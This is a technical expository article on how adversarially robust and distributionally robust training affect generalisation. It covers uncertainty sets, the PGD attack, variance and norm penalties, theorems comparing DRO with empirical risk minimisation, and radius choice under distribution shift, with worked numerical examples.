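# Generalisation under adversarially robust and distributionally robust training

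## Average-loss training, worst-case training and three meanings of generalisation

A machine-learning model generalises when it performs well on data outside the sample used to fit it. Ordinary training chooses the parameters with the lowest average loss on that sample. Worst-case training replaces the average with the highest loss that an imagined adversary could cause within a fixed limit, called the radius. The adversary alters each input slightly in adversarial training and shifts the whole data distribution in distributionally robust optimisation (DRO). Adversarial training grew out of attempts to protect image classifiers against tiny, deliberate changes to their inputs. DRO is older and comes from operations research. *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, a survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), traces it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock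 knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

### Loss, risk and overfitting

Take a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Each example is a pair (x, y), where x is a list of pixel values and y is the correct label. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ. The loss ℓ(θ; x, y) is a number that grows as the model's answer on the example gets worse. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so that the average loss is the error rate; training usually needs a smoother loss, because the 0–1 loss has no useful gradient. If examples come from a distribution P, the natural thing to minimise is the population risk, the expected loss on a fresh example:

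R(θ) = E_P[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

Nobody knows P. What one has is a training sample of n examples drawn independently from it, and empirical risk minimisation (ERM) minimises the average over those:

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(θ; xᵢ, yᵢ)

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish two ways a low training loss can mislead. One is overfitting, where a flexible model can fit chance patterns in its sample, reach almost no training loss, and still do badly on new photographs from the same P. The other is distribution shift, where people use the model on data from another distribution, such as photographs from a different camera. More data from P solves the first problem but may not solve the second. DRO is meant for both problems, but not for training data that already contain outliers or errors. For such data, Blanchet and colleagues point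 out, it is better to be optimistic and correct for the points that look corrupt, whereas DRO tends to give high-loss points more influence.

### The two worst-case objectives

Adversarial training puts a maximum inside the sum. In the form used by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, and averaged over the sample, the problem is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

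Each example has its own perturbation δᵢ, whose size is at most the radius ε, and its label stays fixed. The norm ‖·‖ used to measure size determines which perturbations are allowed. The maximum norm (ℓ∞) lets each pixel change by up to ε, while the Euclidean norm (ℓ2) limits the combined change across all pixels to ε. When ε = 0, the problem reduces to ERM.

DRO leaves the loss alone and puts the maximum over distributions:

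min over θ of sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

U is the uncertainty set, often called the ambiguity set. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe its two extremes. If U held only the true distribution, DRO would minimise the population risk. If U held every distribution on the possible data, the adversary would put all its weight on the worst data point, and DRO would not use any knowledge of probabilities. In practice U is usually a neighbourhood of the empirical distribution, which gives each of the n training examples weight 1/n.

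### Three uncertainty sets

A divergence ball lets the adversary reweight the examples. With weights wᵢ that sum to 1, the constraint is

(1/n) Σᵢ φ(n wᵢ) ≤ r

where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, so equal weights cost nothing. The radius r has no physical unit; it measures departure from equal weighting. For the Pearson χ² divergence, φ(s) = (s − 1)², and spreading all the weight evenly over k of the n examples costs exactly n/k − 1. With 100 examples, a radius of 1 therefore lets the adversary discard any 50 and double the weight of the rest. A radius of 3 lets it concentrate on 25, and a radius of 99 on the single worst example. Under this divergence, and under the better-known Kullback–Leibler divergence, the adversary cannot invent an example that is absent from the sample.

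A Wasserstein ball lets the adversary move the examples. The usual picture is of two piles of sand: one reshapes the first into the second, and the Wasserstein distance records how far the sand had to travel under the best plan. For the Wasserstein-p distance, with p a finite number of at least 1,

W_p(Q, P̂) = min over plans of (E[distanceᵖ])^(1/p)

Here P̂ is the training sample and the expectation is taken over the mass moved. The radius is now a distance in the space of inputs. As p grows, longer moves count for more, and Kuhn and colleagues prove that the limit W∞ depends only on the longest distance any mass moves, however small that mass is.

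The choice of p strongly affects what the adversary can do. Suppose there are 100 points and the radius is 0.1. In a Wasserstein-∞ ball, the adversary can move every point by up to 0.1. In a Wasserstein-1 ball, only the average move must stay within 0.1, so the adversary can also move one point by 10 and leave the other 99 in place. With p = 2, the furthest it can move one point, with the rest left in place, is 1. Because an average never exceeds a maximum, the Wasserstein-1 ball contains the Wasserstein-∞ ball of the same radius, and its worst-case loss is at least as high. Two papers that both report a radius of 0.1 may therefore use very different adversaries if their values of p differ.

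The third set consists of mixtures of groups. Suppose the data fall into predefined groups with distributions P₁, …, P_m, and let U contain every mixture Σ q_g P_g with non-negative shares q_g that sum to 1. The expected loss of a mixture is the weighted average of the group losses, so the largest expected loss over U equals the largest group loss. DRO over this set is called group DRO. Its plain form has no radius, and the choice of groups determines which distributions U contains. A radius can be added by keeping the shares close to those in the sample.

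In a made-up example, model A has an error rate of 2% on a majority group and 40% on a minority group, while model B has 8% and 12%. If the minority makes up a tenth of the data, the average error is 5.8% for A and 8.4% for B, so ERM on the error rate selects A. Group DRO selects B because its worst-group error is 12%, compared with 40% for A. Which model is better in use depends on the population it is applied to, and B has the lower average error once the minority share exceeds about 18%.

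### Adversarial training as a case of DRO

Adversarial training with radius ε is the same problem as DRO over a Wasserstein-∞ ball of radius ε, provided that the adversary may not change labels. Wang, Gao and Xie (2024) state this equivalence for the training sample in *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning*. Perturbing each training example by at most ε produces a distribution in the ball, because no mass moves further than ε. The DRO adversary can therefore do at least as much harm as the input-perturbing one. It can do no more, because each bit of mass in any distribution in the ball comes from a training example at most ε away. The loss on that mass is no higher than the worst loss within ε of that example, and averaging over the examples gives the bound.

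*Adversarial flows* (2024) imposes the label condition through a distance that behaves like W∞ on the inputs and becomes infinite if any mass changes its label. The equality also holds for any data distribution, not only for finite samples, by a lemma in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021), which credits it to earlier papers by Staib and Jegelka and by Zhu and colleagues.

So adversarial training is an unusual member of the DRO family, because it puts a hard limit on how far each point can move. With a hard limit, a tiny change in the data can make the best achievable worst-case error jump. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, give an example with three equally common classes, located at (0, 1), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). The adversary can move each point by up to 1, measured as the sum of the absolute changes in its coordinates. It can therefore move all three classes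 to the origin, where no classifier can tell them apart, and the best possible error is 2/3. If the third class starts even slightly further out, the adversary can no longer make it overlap with the others, and the error drops to 1/3. To obtain their statistical results, Kim and Kwon replace the hard limit with smoother transport costs, such as (distance/ε)ᵖ, which approaches the hard limit as p grows. A theorem proved for a smoother cost does not automatically hold for adversarial training as practised.

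### The worst case for a linear classifier

For a linear classifier one can solve the adversary's problem exactly. Let the label y be +1 or −1, and let the classifier predict the sign of w·x, where w is a vector of weights. The margin y w·x is positive when the prediction is right, and the usual losses fall as the margin rises, so the adversary wants the smallest margin it can get. If it may change each coordinate by at most ε, the margin becomes

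y w·(x + δ) = y w·x + Σⱼ y wⱼ δⱼ

Each term of the sum is at least −ε|wⱼ|, and the adversary reaches that value by setting δⱼ = −y ε sign(wⱼ). It can do so in every coordinate at once. The worst-case margin is therefore

y w·x − ε‖w‖₁

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights.

A linear classifier with weights w = (3, −1) has an ordinary margin of 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 on the input x = (0.5, 0.5) with label y = +1. Since ‖w‖₁ = 4, changing each coordinate by up to ε can lower the margin by 4ε. At ε = 0.1, the worst perturbation moves the input to (0.4, 0.6) and the margin falls to 0.6. At ε = 0.25, the margin is zero. At ε = 0.3, the input becomes (0.2, 0.8), the margin is −0.2, and the classifier gets the example wrong. High dimension makes this worse. With 1,000 coordinates of weight 0.1 each, changing each coordinate by only 0.01 can lower the margin by 1.

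The sum of absolute weights appears because the ℓ1 norm is the dual of the maximum norm. Blanchet and colleagues show more generally that an adversary limited in one norm acts on a linear model through the dual norm of its weights. This is why worst-case training often behaves like a penalty on large weights.

### The PGD attack

Neural networks allow no such formula. Wang and colleagues note that finding the worst perturbation exactly is NP-hard for networks with the common ReLU activation, so in practice adversarial training relies on an approximate search. The standard one is the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack. For a limit of ε per coordinate, it runs as follows:

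1. Start from a random perturbation δ inside the allowed ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every coordinate of δ by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip any coordinate that has left the interval from −ε to ε back to its nearest end, then return to step 2 until the chosen number of steps is done.

The training procedure then updates θ on the perturbed inputs and begins a new search on the next batch. In the linear example above, with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, the attack starts at δ = (0.05, −0.02) and moves to (0, 0.03), then to (−0.05, 0.08). The third step reaches (−0.1, 0.13), which clipping changes to (−0.1, 0.1), the exact worst case.

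On a neural network, PGD may miss the worst-case perturbation. Every perturbation it does find is valid, so error under a PGD attack is a lower bound on the true worst-case error, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Rice and colleagues recount that stronger attacks broke many published defences whose apparent strength came from obscured gradients. Their own "robust error" is error under a PGD attack, as are most robust error figures in the experimental literature.

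### Three things that "generalises better" can mean

Clean error is the probability that the model misclassifies an unperturbed test example from the training distribution P. Robust error is the probability that some perturbation within a given radius makes the model misclassify such an example. Robust error is never below clean error, because a perturbation of zero is allowed. Robust error also depends on the radius used in the test, which can differ from the one used in training. Target risk is the expected loss under the shifted distribution T on which the model will be used.

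A method can improve one of these and damage another, as models A and B did above. Claims about robust error need a further division:

robust test error = robust training error + robust generalisation gap

Suppose one model has a robust training error of 40% and a generalisation gap of 5 points, while another has a training error of 10% and a gap of 40 points. The second fits its training set far better, but its robust test error is higher, at 50% compared with 45%. A small gap doesn't by itself show that a model is good, since a model that ignores its input has almost no gap. Rice and colleagues found that training error can keep falling while robust test error rises, and named this robust overfitting. Papers also differ in their terminology. Kim and Kwon use "generalization error" for the amount by which a learned classifier's robust risk exceeds the lowest that any classifier could reach,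 which is neither the gap nor the test error.

For target risk, DRO comes with a simple guarantee. If T lies in the uncertainty set U, then

E_T[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ≤ sup over Q in U of E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)]

and the training objective is an upper bound on the loss in use. But the bound says nothing when T lies outside U, and even inside U it does not show that DRO beats ERM on T. The DRO solution has the lowest ceiling over the whole set; ERM may still have the lower loss at the one distribution that matters.

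Four kinds of evidence bear on the three criteria. Theorems cover whole classes of distributions, but their bounds are sometimes far above the errors that occur in practice. Models simple enough to solve exactly, mostly linear ones on synthetic data, give the error rather than a bound on it and show which feature of the data drives it. Training experiments on images measure clean error directly, but they measure robust error only to the extent that the attack can find it. Comparisons on natural shifts, such as new hospitals or rare groups, measure target risk, but only for shifts on which somebody has collected data.

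## Small uncertainty sets and worst-case loss as regularisation

DRO can be useful even when the test data come from the training distribution P. If the uncertainty set contains the distributions that P might plausibly be, minimising the worst-case loss over it should guard against overfitting. Chance differences between the sample and P fade as the sample size n grows, so the radius of the set should shrink too. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, note that most guarantees for DRO require such a shrinking radius, so lasting shifts need a different theory. Most of the theorems below use excess risk, which is the population risk of the chosen model minus the lowest population risk in the model class.

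### The variance penalty of a chi-square ball

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, use a χ² ball whose radius, in the units of the previous section, is r = 2ρ/n. The number ρ sets how cautious the method is. Fix a model and write zᵢ for its loss on example i, z̄ for the mean of these losses and s² for their variance. The adversary chooses weights wᵢ = 1/n + uᵢ. Because the weights sum to 1, the changes uᵢ sum to 0, and the ball requires Σ uᵢ² ≤ 2ρ/n². The reweighted loss is

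Σ wᵢzᵢ = z̄ + Σ uᵢ(zᵢ − z̄)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the last sum is at most the length of the vector u times the length of the vector of deviations zᵢ − z̄. Those lengths are at most √(2ρ)/n and exactly s√n. The adversary reaches the limit by changing each weight in proportion to how far that example's loss lies above or below the mean. Hence

worst-case loss = z̄ + √(2ρs²/n)

The formula is exact as long as no example's loss lies more than √(n/(2ρ)) standard deviations below the mean. Otherwise it would require negative weights, which are not allowed, so the worst-case loss is a little lower than the formula gives. For losses confined to a range of width M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that the shortfall is at most 2Mρ/n, which shrinks faster than the penalty.

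Suppose model A misclassifies 20% of examples, so its loss has mean 0.20 and variance 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Model B has a loss of exactly 0.21 on every example. ERM picks A at any sample size because A has the lower mean loss. With ρ = 2, DRO adds a penalty of 2s/√n, or two standard errors of the mean loss. At n = 100 this raises A's score to 0.28 and leaves B's at 0.21, so DRO picks B. The adversary reaches 0.28 by raising the weight of each of A's 20 errors from 0.010 to 0.014 and lowering the weight of each of the other 80 examples to 0.009. At n = 100,000, A scores about 0.2025 and DRO picks A. The switch comes at n = 6,400, where A's penalty equals the 0.01 difference between the means.

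If A's population risk is 0.20, DRO makes the wrong choice at n = 100. But the learner sees only a sample mean with a standard error of 0.04, so A's true risk could easily be above 0.21. The chance of being misled by a low sample mean grows with the number of candidates. Among thousands of models with highly variable losses, the one with the lowest sample loss probably owes part of its score to luck, and the variance penalty adjusts for this.

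The variance of the loss is usually not a convex function of the parameters, even for a loss as simple as |θ − x|, so adding a variance penalty directly to the training loss may lead minimisation to a poor local minimum. The worst-case loss is a maximum of weighted averages of losses, so it is convex whenever the loss is. DRO therefore makes it practical to penalise variance when the loss is convex.

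For linear models with d parameters and losses between 0 and M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that, with high probability,

R(θ_DRO) ≤ min over θ of { R(θ) + 2√(2ρ·Var(θ)/n) } + 11Mρ/n

where Var(θ) is the variance of the loss under P. If some model has both low risk and low variance, DRO does nearly as well as that model. The probability is high only when ρ grows at least in proportion to d log n, so the richness of the model class enters through the radius, and a fixed ρ = 2 doesn't earn the guarantee.

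A common bound for ERM has a similar form, but with M times the risk of the best model in place of the variance of its loss. This can be a much larger quantity. In regression with absolute error, noise distributed uniformly between −1 and 1, and M = 100, the variance is 1/12, while M times the risk is 50. However, this compares only upper bounds, which Duchi and Namkoong concede are not always sharp, and ERM may do much better than its bound.

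### Norm penalties from a Wasserstein ball

The χ² adversary exploits differences in loss between examples. The Wasserstein adversary exploits the rise in loss when an input moves. Consider linear regression, which predicts an outcome y by θ·x, with absolute error |y − θ·x|. Let the adversary move the inputs but not the outcomes, and measure each move by the largest change in any coordinate. As with the linear classifier earlier, a move changes the prediction by at most ‖θ‖₁ times its size. In a Wasserstein-1 ball the average move is at most r, so the mean loss can rise by at most r‖θ‖₁. The adversary achieves this rise by moving every input a distance r in the direction that takes the prediction further from the outcome. So

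worst-case loss = mean absolute error + r‖θ‖₁

This is the penalty of the lasso, a regression method that sets many weights to exactly zero. The same formula holds for the Wasserstein-∞ ball because the worst case moves every point by exactly r, so adversarial training of a linear model with this loss is also lasso-type regression. Lam (2021), in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*, cites the general version for Wasserstein-1, in which the penalty is r times the steepest slope of the loss when the loss is convex in the data and the data may range over the whole space.

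Squared error and a Wasserstein-2 ball with Euclidean distance lead to a ridge-type penalty instead. The adversary can change the residuals by at most r‖θ‖₂ in root mean square, so the triangle inequality gives

worst-case mean squared error = (√MSE + r‖θ‖₂)²

where MSE is the mean squared error on the sample. Moving each input in proportion to its residual attains the value. With θ = (3, −1), an MSE of 1 and r = 0.1, the worst case is (1 + 0.316)², or about 1.73. Ridge regression minimises MSE + λ‖θ‖₂². Setting both gradients to zero shows that a DRO solution with non-zero weights and non-zero error is also a ridge solution, with λ = r√MSE/‖θ‖₂. Choosing the radius amounts to choosing the strength of a familiar penalty.

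For a neural network, the equality becomes an approximation. A small perturbation δ raises the loss by roughly the input gradient times δ, so adversarial training with a small radius ε adds a penalty of about ε times the average dual norm of that gradient. Wasserstein-2 DRO with radius r instead adds about r times the root mean square of that norm. Gradient penalties and variance penalties can differ, because a model with the same loss on every training example has zero variance penalty, however steeply its loss rises between those examples.

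### The price of covering the true distribution

The usual guarantee for DRO depends on coverage. If the ball around the sample contains P, the earlier bound on target risk applies to P itself. Choosing r large enough that the ball contains P with, say, 95% probability therefore makes the minimised training objective a 95% upper confidence bound on the true risk of the resulting model. This argument requires a large enough radius but no assumption about the model class.

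Li and colleagues trace the standard radius for Wasserstein balls, of order n^(−1/max(2,d)) for d-dimensional data, to work by Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn in 2018. The rate reflects the gaps between sample points. If a d-dimensional unit cube is divided into n equal cells, each cell has sides of length n^(−1/d), and even an evenly spread sample leaves gaps of about that size. A typical bit of mass must travel across such a gap to turn the sample into a continuous P.

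Ignoring constants, the radius for n = 10,000 is about 0.40 at d = 10 and 0.91 at d = 100, whereas the rate n^(−1/2) would give 0.01. If every coordinate runs from 0 to 1 and distance is the largest change in any coordinate, a radius of 0.91 lets the adversary move every input almost the full width of the data. In the lasso example, the penalty would be 91 times as heavy as at a radius of 0.01. Adding data shrinks the radius very slowly, since halving it takes about 1,000 times as many examples at d = 10 and 2¹⁰⁰ times as many at d = 100.

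A χ² ball around the sample has a different defect, which is that it never contains a continuous P at any radius, because every distribution in the ball puts all its mass on the training examples. Lam points out that the worst-case loss can still be a valid upper confidence bound on the true risk, through the variance expansion. A ball that contains P is therefore sufficient for a guarantee but not necessary, and two lines of work on Wasserstein balls use this fact.

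Blanchet, Kang and Murthy, in a 2019 paper that Li and colleagues summarise, require only that the ball contain some distribution with the same optimal parameter as P. Estimating a mean under squared error shows why a much smaller ball is then enough. The optimal parameter is the mean μ of P, so any distribution with mean μ will do, and shifting every sample point by μ − x̄, where x̄ is the sample mean, produces one. The shift is of order n^(−1/2). With 100 independent coordinates of variance 1 and n = 10,000, it is about 0.1 in Euclidean distance. The dimension affects the constant but not the exponent. This approach gives a confidence region for the optimal parameter that is valid as n tends to infinity.

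Gao drops coverage and works with the penalty. As Zeng and Lam (2021), in *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, describe this approach, one shows that for every model in the class at once

population risk ≤ sample loss + C/√n + a remainder of order 1/n

where C measures how sensitive the model's loss is to its inputs. A Wasserstein ball with a radius of order n^(−1/2) generates a penalty of this size, so its worst-case loss bounds the true risk even though P itself may lie far outside the ball. To control all the models together, Gao uses localised Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a restricted part of the class can match random plus and minus signs. The dependence on d disappears from the exponent, and the richness of the class comes back in.

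Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization via Targeted Integral Probability Metrics for General Data Processes*, change the set instead. An integral probability metric compares two distributions by the largest difference in their expectations over some collection of test functions. Wasserstein-1 distance, for example, uses all functions with slope at most 1. Fang and colleagues use only the losses of the models under consideration. Apart from a cap on the second moment, their set contains every Q such that

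E_Q[ℓ(θ; x, y)] − E_P̂[ℓ(θ; x, y)] ≤ r for every θ in the class

The radius is now an amount of loss, and Q may lie far from the sample in input space as long as no model's expected loss rises by more than r. A radius of order n^(−1/2), up to logarithmic factors, is enough for the set to contain P, and the excess risk has the same order. The exponent doesn't worsen with the dimension of the data, though the constants may. Fang and colleagues extend the result to heavy-tailed losses, observations from a Markov chain, samples with outliers, and incomplete data, provided that an estimate of each individual model's loss concentrates around the true value.

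For ordinary independent data, this fixes a defect of Wasserstein DRO but doesn't establish an advantage over ERM. If no model's population risk exceeds its sample loss by more than r, then ERM's excess risk is at most r plus the sampling error in the best model's loss. So when P lies inside the set, both methods have about the same guarantee.

### Bounds that involve only the best model

Full coverage does buy something in return for its large radius. Write W(θ) for the worst-case loss of a model, θ* for the model with the lowest population risk and θ_DRO for the one that minimises W. Zeng and Lam observe that if the ball contains P, then

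R(θ_DRO) ≤ W(θ_DRO) ≤ W(θ*)

The first inequality follows from coverage, and the second holds because θ_DRO minimises W. Subtracting R(θ*) shows that the excess risk is at most W(θ*) − R(θ*), the amount by which the adversary can raise the loss of the best model. This bound involves no other model. An analogous proof for ERM must bound the difference between population risk and sample loss at the ERM solution. That solution depends on the sample, so the usual proof bounds the difference for every model in the class.

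With a Wasserstein-1 ball, every distribution in the set is within 2r of P, because it is at most r from the sample and the sample is at most r from P. The bound is therefore 2r times the steepest slope of the best model's loss. Zeng and Lam assume that P has light tails, and r shrinks at the slow rate n^(−1/max(2,d)). Enlarging the model class, however much, doesn't change the bound unless the larger class contains a better model, which then becomes θ*. Zeng and Lam therefore recommend the method for problems where a rich model class is a greater difficulty than a slow rate.

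Zeng and Lam prove a bound on excess risk that shrinks at the rate n^(−1/2), using maximum mean discrepancy. This is an integral probability metric whose test functions come from a space of smooth functions defined by a similarity measure called a kernel. For the common Gaussian kernel at 95% confidence and n = 10,000, the bound is about 0.069 times the norm, in that space, of the best model's loss, whatever the dimension. However, this space contains no non-zero polynomials, so squared error in a linear model generally has no finite norm there. Zeng and Lam can approximate such losses, but the rate they prove then slows to a power of log n.

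Zeng and Lam's χ² result, for distributions on m possible values, also has the rate n^(−1/2), but it requires n to be at least 10⁶m²/(p³δ²), where p is the smallest probability and 1 − δ is the confidence. With ten equally likely values and 95% confidence, that is 4 × 10¹³ examples, too many for the theorem to explain results on real data sets. Zeng and Lam also note that their bound for maximum mean discrepancy is worse than ERM's when the model class is much smaller than the ball of test functions that the proof has to control.

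A simulation in five dimensions illustrates the theory. The loss is ½‖θ − v‖² + z·(θ − v), where the learner knows v and z is noise, uniform on [−B, B] in each coordinate. The best parameter is v. ERM returns v minus the average noise in the sample, and with B = 100 and n = 200 its excess risk is of order 10 over 500 trials. DRO, with the best radius from a grid, has an excess risk below 10⁻²⁰. The problem is ideal for DRO because the loss at θ = v is zero for every z, so the adversary cannot increase it. Any other θ might have a lower average loss than v on some samples by chance, but a sufficiently large radius removes that advantage.

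### Problems in which the variance penalty beats ERM

Duchi and Namkoong prove a gap in learning speed on a similar problem. An observation X equals 1 or −1 with probability (1 − δ)/2 each, and 0 with probability δ. The task is to estimate the median with the loss |θ − X| − |X|, for θ between −1 and 1. The population risk is δ|θ|, so the best estimate is θ = 0, and the worst, θ = 1 and θ = −1, have risk δ.

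Now let δ = 1/√n. In a sample of 10,000, about 100 observations are 0, and the difference between the numbers of 1s and −1s is typically also about 100. ERM returns the sample median, which is 1 or −1 whenever this difference exceeds the number of zeros. By a normal approximation, this happens in about 32% of samples, and each time the excess risk is 0.01. The χ² penalty with ρ = 2 adds about 2|θ|/√n to the objective, so DRO leaves 0 only if the difference exceeds the number of zeros by more than 200, which happens in about 0.3% of samples.

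Duchi and Namkoong show that if ρ grows as 3 log n, the excess risk of DRO is at most 45 log n/n with probability at least 1 − 4/n, while ERM has an excess risk of at least n^(−1/2) with a probability that does not vanish. The DRO bound shrinks much faster as n grows, but at n = 10,000 it is 0.041, which is above the worst possible answer's excess risk of 0.01. The bound becomes informative only beyond roughly 330,000 observations.

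Duchi and Namkoong call the example specially constructed, and two features of the construction matter. The first is that the distribution changes with n. If δ were fixed at 0.1, a sample of 10,000 would contain about 1,000 zeros against a typical surplus of 100, and ERM would almost never err. The second is the term −|X|, which has no effect on ERM but makes the loss of the best answer constant. Choosing this term requires knowing that the best answer is 0. A ridge or lasso penalty would also do well here, because it pulls θ towards 0. If 5 were added to every observation and to θ's range, those penalties would pull θ towards the wrong value, but the χ² penalty would work as before.

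### Smooth problems with ample data

Even Duchi and Namkoong state that DRO cannot dominate ERM. In a correctly specified linear regression with Gaussian noise, least squares is essentially optimal, and their method adds a bias of order √(ρ/n). Lam turns this concession into a general theorem. With a single parameter the argument is short. When the risk is smooth, the ERM solution misses θ* by about Y/√n, where Y is a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ². A small penalty or uncertainty set of strength λ moves the solution by a further λK, where K is a constant. Near its minimum the risk is a parabola with curvature H, so

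excess risk ≈ ½H(Y/√n + λK)²

Averaged over samples, this is ½H(σ²/n + λ²K²), which is lowest at λ = 0. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, the extra term is negligible and DRO matches ERM. If λ shrinks more slowly, the extra term dominates. For a χ² ball, λ is the square root of the radius, so the usual radius of 2ρ/n makes the two terms comparable. A bias of one standard error, σ/√n, doubles the expected excess risk.

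Lam proves that, in the limit, ERM does at least as well on average and under every non-decreasing convex function of excess risk, including those that penalise large values heavily. The theorem covers divergence balls (including χ² and Kullback–Leibler), Wasserstein-1 balls with convex losses, and ordinary regularisation. It assumes that P and the number of parameters stay fixed as n grows, that the radius tends to 0, and that the solution varies smoothly with both the data and λ. The displacement K must also affect the risk. If the penalty moves the solution only in directions where the risk is flat, the comparison is inconclusive.

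The examples in which DRO does better violate these assumptions. In the median problem, the distribution changes with n, and the risk δ|θ| has a kink at its minimum. In Zeng and Lam's simulation, the risk is smooth, but the best model's loss has zero variance. The penalty has a kink where the variance is zero, which keeps the DRO solution from moving when the sample changes slightly. Lam's formula for K under a divergence ball divides by the standard deviation of the best model's loss, so it is undefined in this case.

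Such cases are narrower than they may appear. If losses cannot be negative and the best model has zero loss, its loss also has no variance, but Duchi and Namkoong's own bounds give ERM the same fast rate as DRO. In both examples, ERM can select other models because their losses can be negative on some data. Ordinary regression with noisy outcomes has neither kink, the best model's loss varies, and Lam's theorem applies once n is large relative to the number of parameters.

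The theorem is consistent with the old result that a well-chosen ridge penalty always lowers expected error. Lam explains that the gain from the penalty is of order 1/n², while the error itself is of order 1/n. The relative size of the gain depends on the dimension. For example, suppose we estimate a mean vector μ of length 1 from n observations with unit variance in each of d coordinates. The sample mean has an expected squared error of d/n, and shrinking it towards zero by the best factor cuts that error by the fraction (d/n)/(1 + d/n). With n = 10,000, the cut is 0.05% when d = 5 and 50% when d = 10,000, although finding the best factor requires knowing the length of μ. Regularisation can help much more when there are as many parameters as examples, but Lam's assumption of a fixed dimension no longer describes that case.

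## Choosing the radius when the data distribution shifts

Lam's theorem assumes that people use the model on P. Chan, Van Parys and Bennouna note in *From Distributional Robustness to Robust Statistics* (2024) that the effect of a distribution shift typically remains however much data one collects. A shrinking radius is therefore much less appealing when the target distribution T differs from P, and protection against a lasting shift needs a radius that does not shrink to zero. Suppose T lies at Wasserstein-1 distance 0.5 from P and the radius is n^(−1/2). The radius is 0.1 at n = 100 and 0.01 at n = 10,000. The ball shrinks towards P while T stays 0.5 away, so DRO ends up choosing the model that is best on P, as ERM does.

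One option is to give sampling error and shift separate allowances. The uncertainty set that Chan and his co-authors study contains every distribution that the adversary can reach from the sample in two steps. The first step stays within a Kullback–Leibler limit, which can shrink as n grows, and the second moves up to a fixed fraction α of the probability mass anywhere it likes. This second step is expensive. It raises the worst-case loss to at least

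(1 − α) × mean loss + α × largest possible loss

If the loss is unbounded, the worst-case expected loss is infinite for every model, even with α = 0.001. Chan and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any assumption about the true distribution. Someone who knows that the data are normal, for instance, can often exclude distributions with extra mass at a remote point. Wasserstein balls avoid the problem differently, by limiting the average distance the adversary can move probability mass.

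### Guarantees at a fixed radius

Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick (2023), in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, show that a Wasserstein-2 ball can cover sampling error and a lasting shift at once. Write Ŵ_r(θ) for the worst-case loss within distance r of the sample, which a computer can calculate, and W_r(θ) for the worst-case loss within distance r of P. With high probability, for every model in the class at once,

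W_a(θ) ≤ Ŵ_r(θ) ≤ W_b(θ), where a² = r(r − r_n) and b² = r(r + r_n)

The correction r_n is of order n^(−1/2) whatever the dimension of the data. If r = 0.2 and r_n = 0.05, then a = √(0.2 × 0.15), or about 0.173, and the training objective is an upper bound on the loss under any T within 0.173 of P. With a hundred times as much data, r_n falls to 0.005 and a rises to about 0.197.

The proof avoids measuring how far the sample is from P, which is where the slow rates of the previous section came from. It rewrites the worst-case loss with a price λ per unit of squared distance:

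Ŵ_r(θ) = min over λ ≥ 0 of { λr² + average over examples z of max over z′ of [ℓ(θ; z′) − λ‖z − z′‖²] }

Sampling affects only the average, which is off by an amount of order n^(−1/2). Dividing that error by λ gives the error in r². Azizian et al. show that λ is at least of order 1/r, so r² changes by at most r·r_n.

The theorem also requires the radius to be below about half of a critical value r_c. The square of r_c is the mean squared distance from a data point to the nearest point where a model's loss is highest, minimised over the models. Beyond r_c, the adversary can move all the data to points where at least one model's loss is highest, so that model's worst-case loss no longer depends on the data. For data spread evenly over the interval from 0 to 1 and losses that peak at one end, r_c is about 0.58, so the theorem covers radii up to about 0.29.

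Azizian and colleagues assume bounded data and smooth losses, which excludes ReLU networks. Le and Malick (2024), in *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, drop the smoothness condition and allow other transport costs. Their smallest admissible radius is c/√n, where c is more than 48 times the product of the largest loss and an entropy integral. The entropy integral measures the richness of the model class and grows like the square root of the number of parameters. If the largest loss and the entropy integral both equal 1, the radius at n = 10,000 must be above 0.48. Le and Malick also bound how far the training objective can exceed the true risk. For Wasserstein-1, the gap is at most L(r + c/√n), where r is the radius and L is the steepest slope of any model's loss with respect to the data.

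None of these results shows whether a larger radius leads to a better model on T.

### A bound on the loss under one target

Li and colleagues address that question by bounding the excess target risk, which is a model's loss on T minus the lowest loss that any model in the class achieves there. Let D be the Wasserstein-1 distance from P to T, and let J_P and J_T be the lowest losses achievable on P and T. For bounded data and losses, with high probability,

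excess target risk of ERM ≤ L·D + (J_P − J_T) + sampling error

excess target risk of DRO ≤ L·max(D − r, 0) + Λ_r + (J_P − J_T) + sampling error

The quantity max(D − r, 0) is the distance from T to the nearest distribution in the ball of radius r around P. It falls as the ball grows and reaches zero once the ball contains T. The regularisation penalty Λ_r is the most that an adversary with radius r can add to the loss of θ*, the best model on P. It rises with r and is at most L·r. The difference J_P − J_T is the same for both methods and is negative when T is the harder distribution. Both sampling errors are of order n^(−1/2), but they are still sizeable in ordinary samples. For example, with losses up to 1, an entropy integral of 1 and 95% confidence, the ERM term is about 0.27 at n = 10,000.

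The DRO bound follows in three steps. Moving from T to the nearest distribution in the ball changes the DRO model's loss by at most L·max(D − r, 0). The model's loss on that distribution is at most its worst-case loss over the ball. Because DRO minimises the worst-case loss, the model's worst-case loss is, up to sampling error, at most the worst-case loss of θ*, which is J_P + Λ_r.

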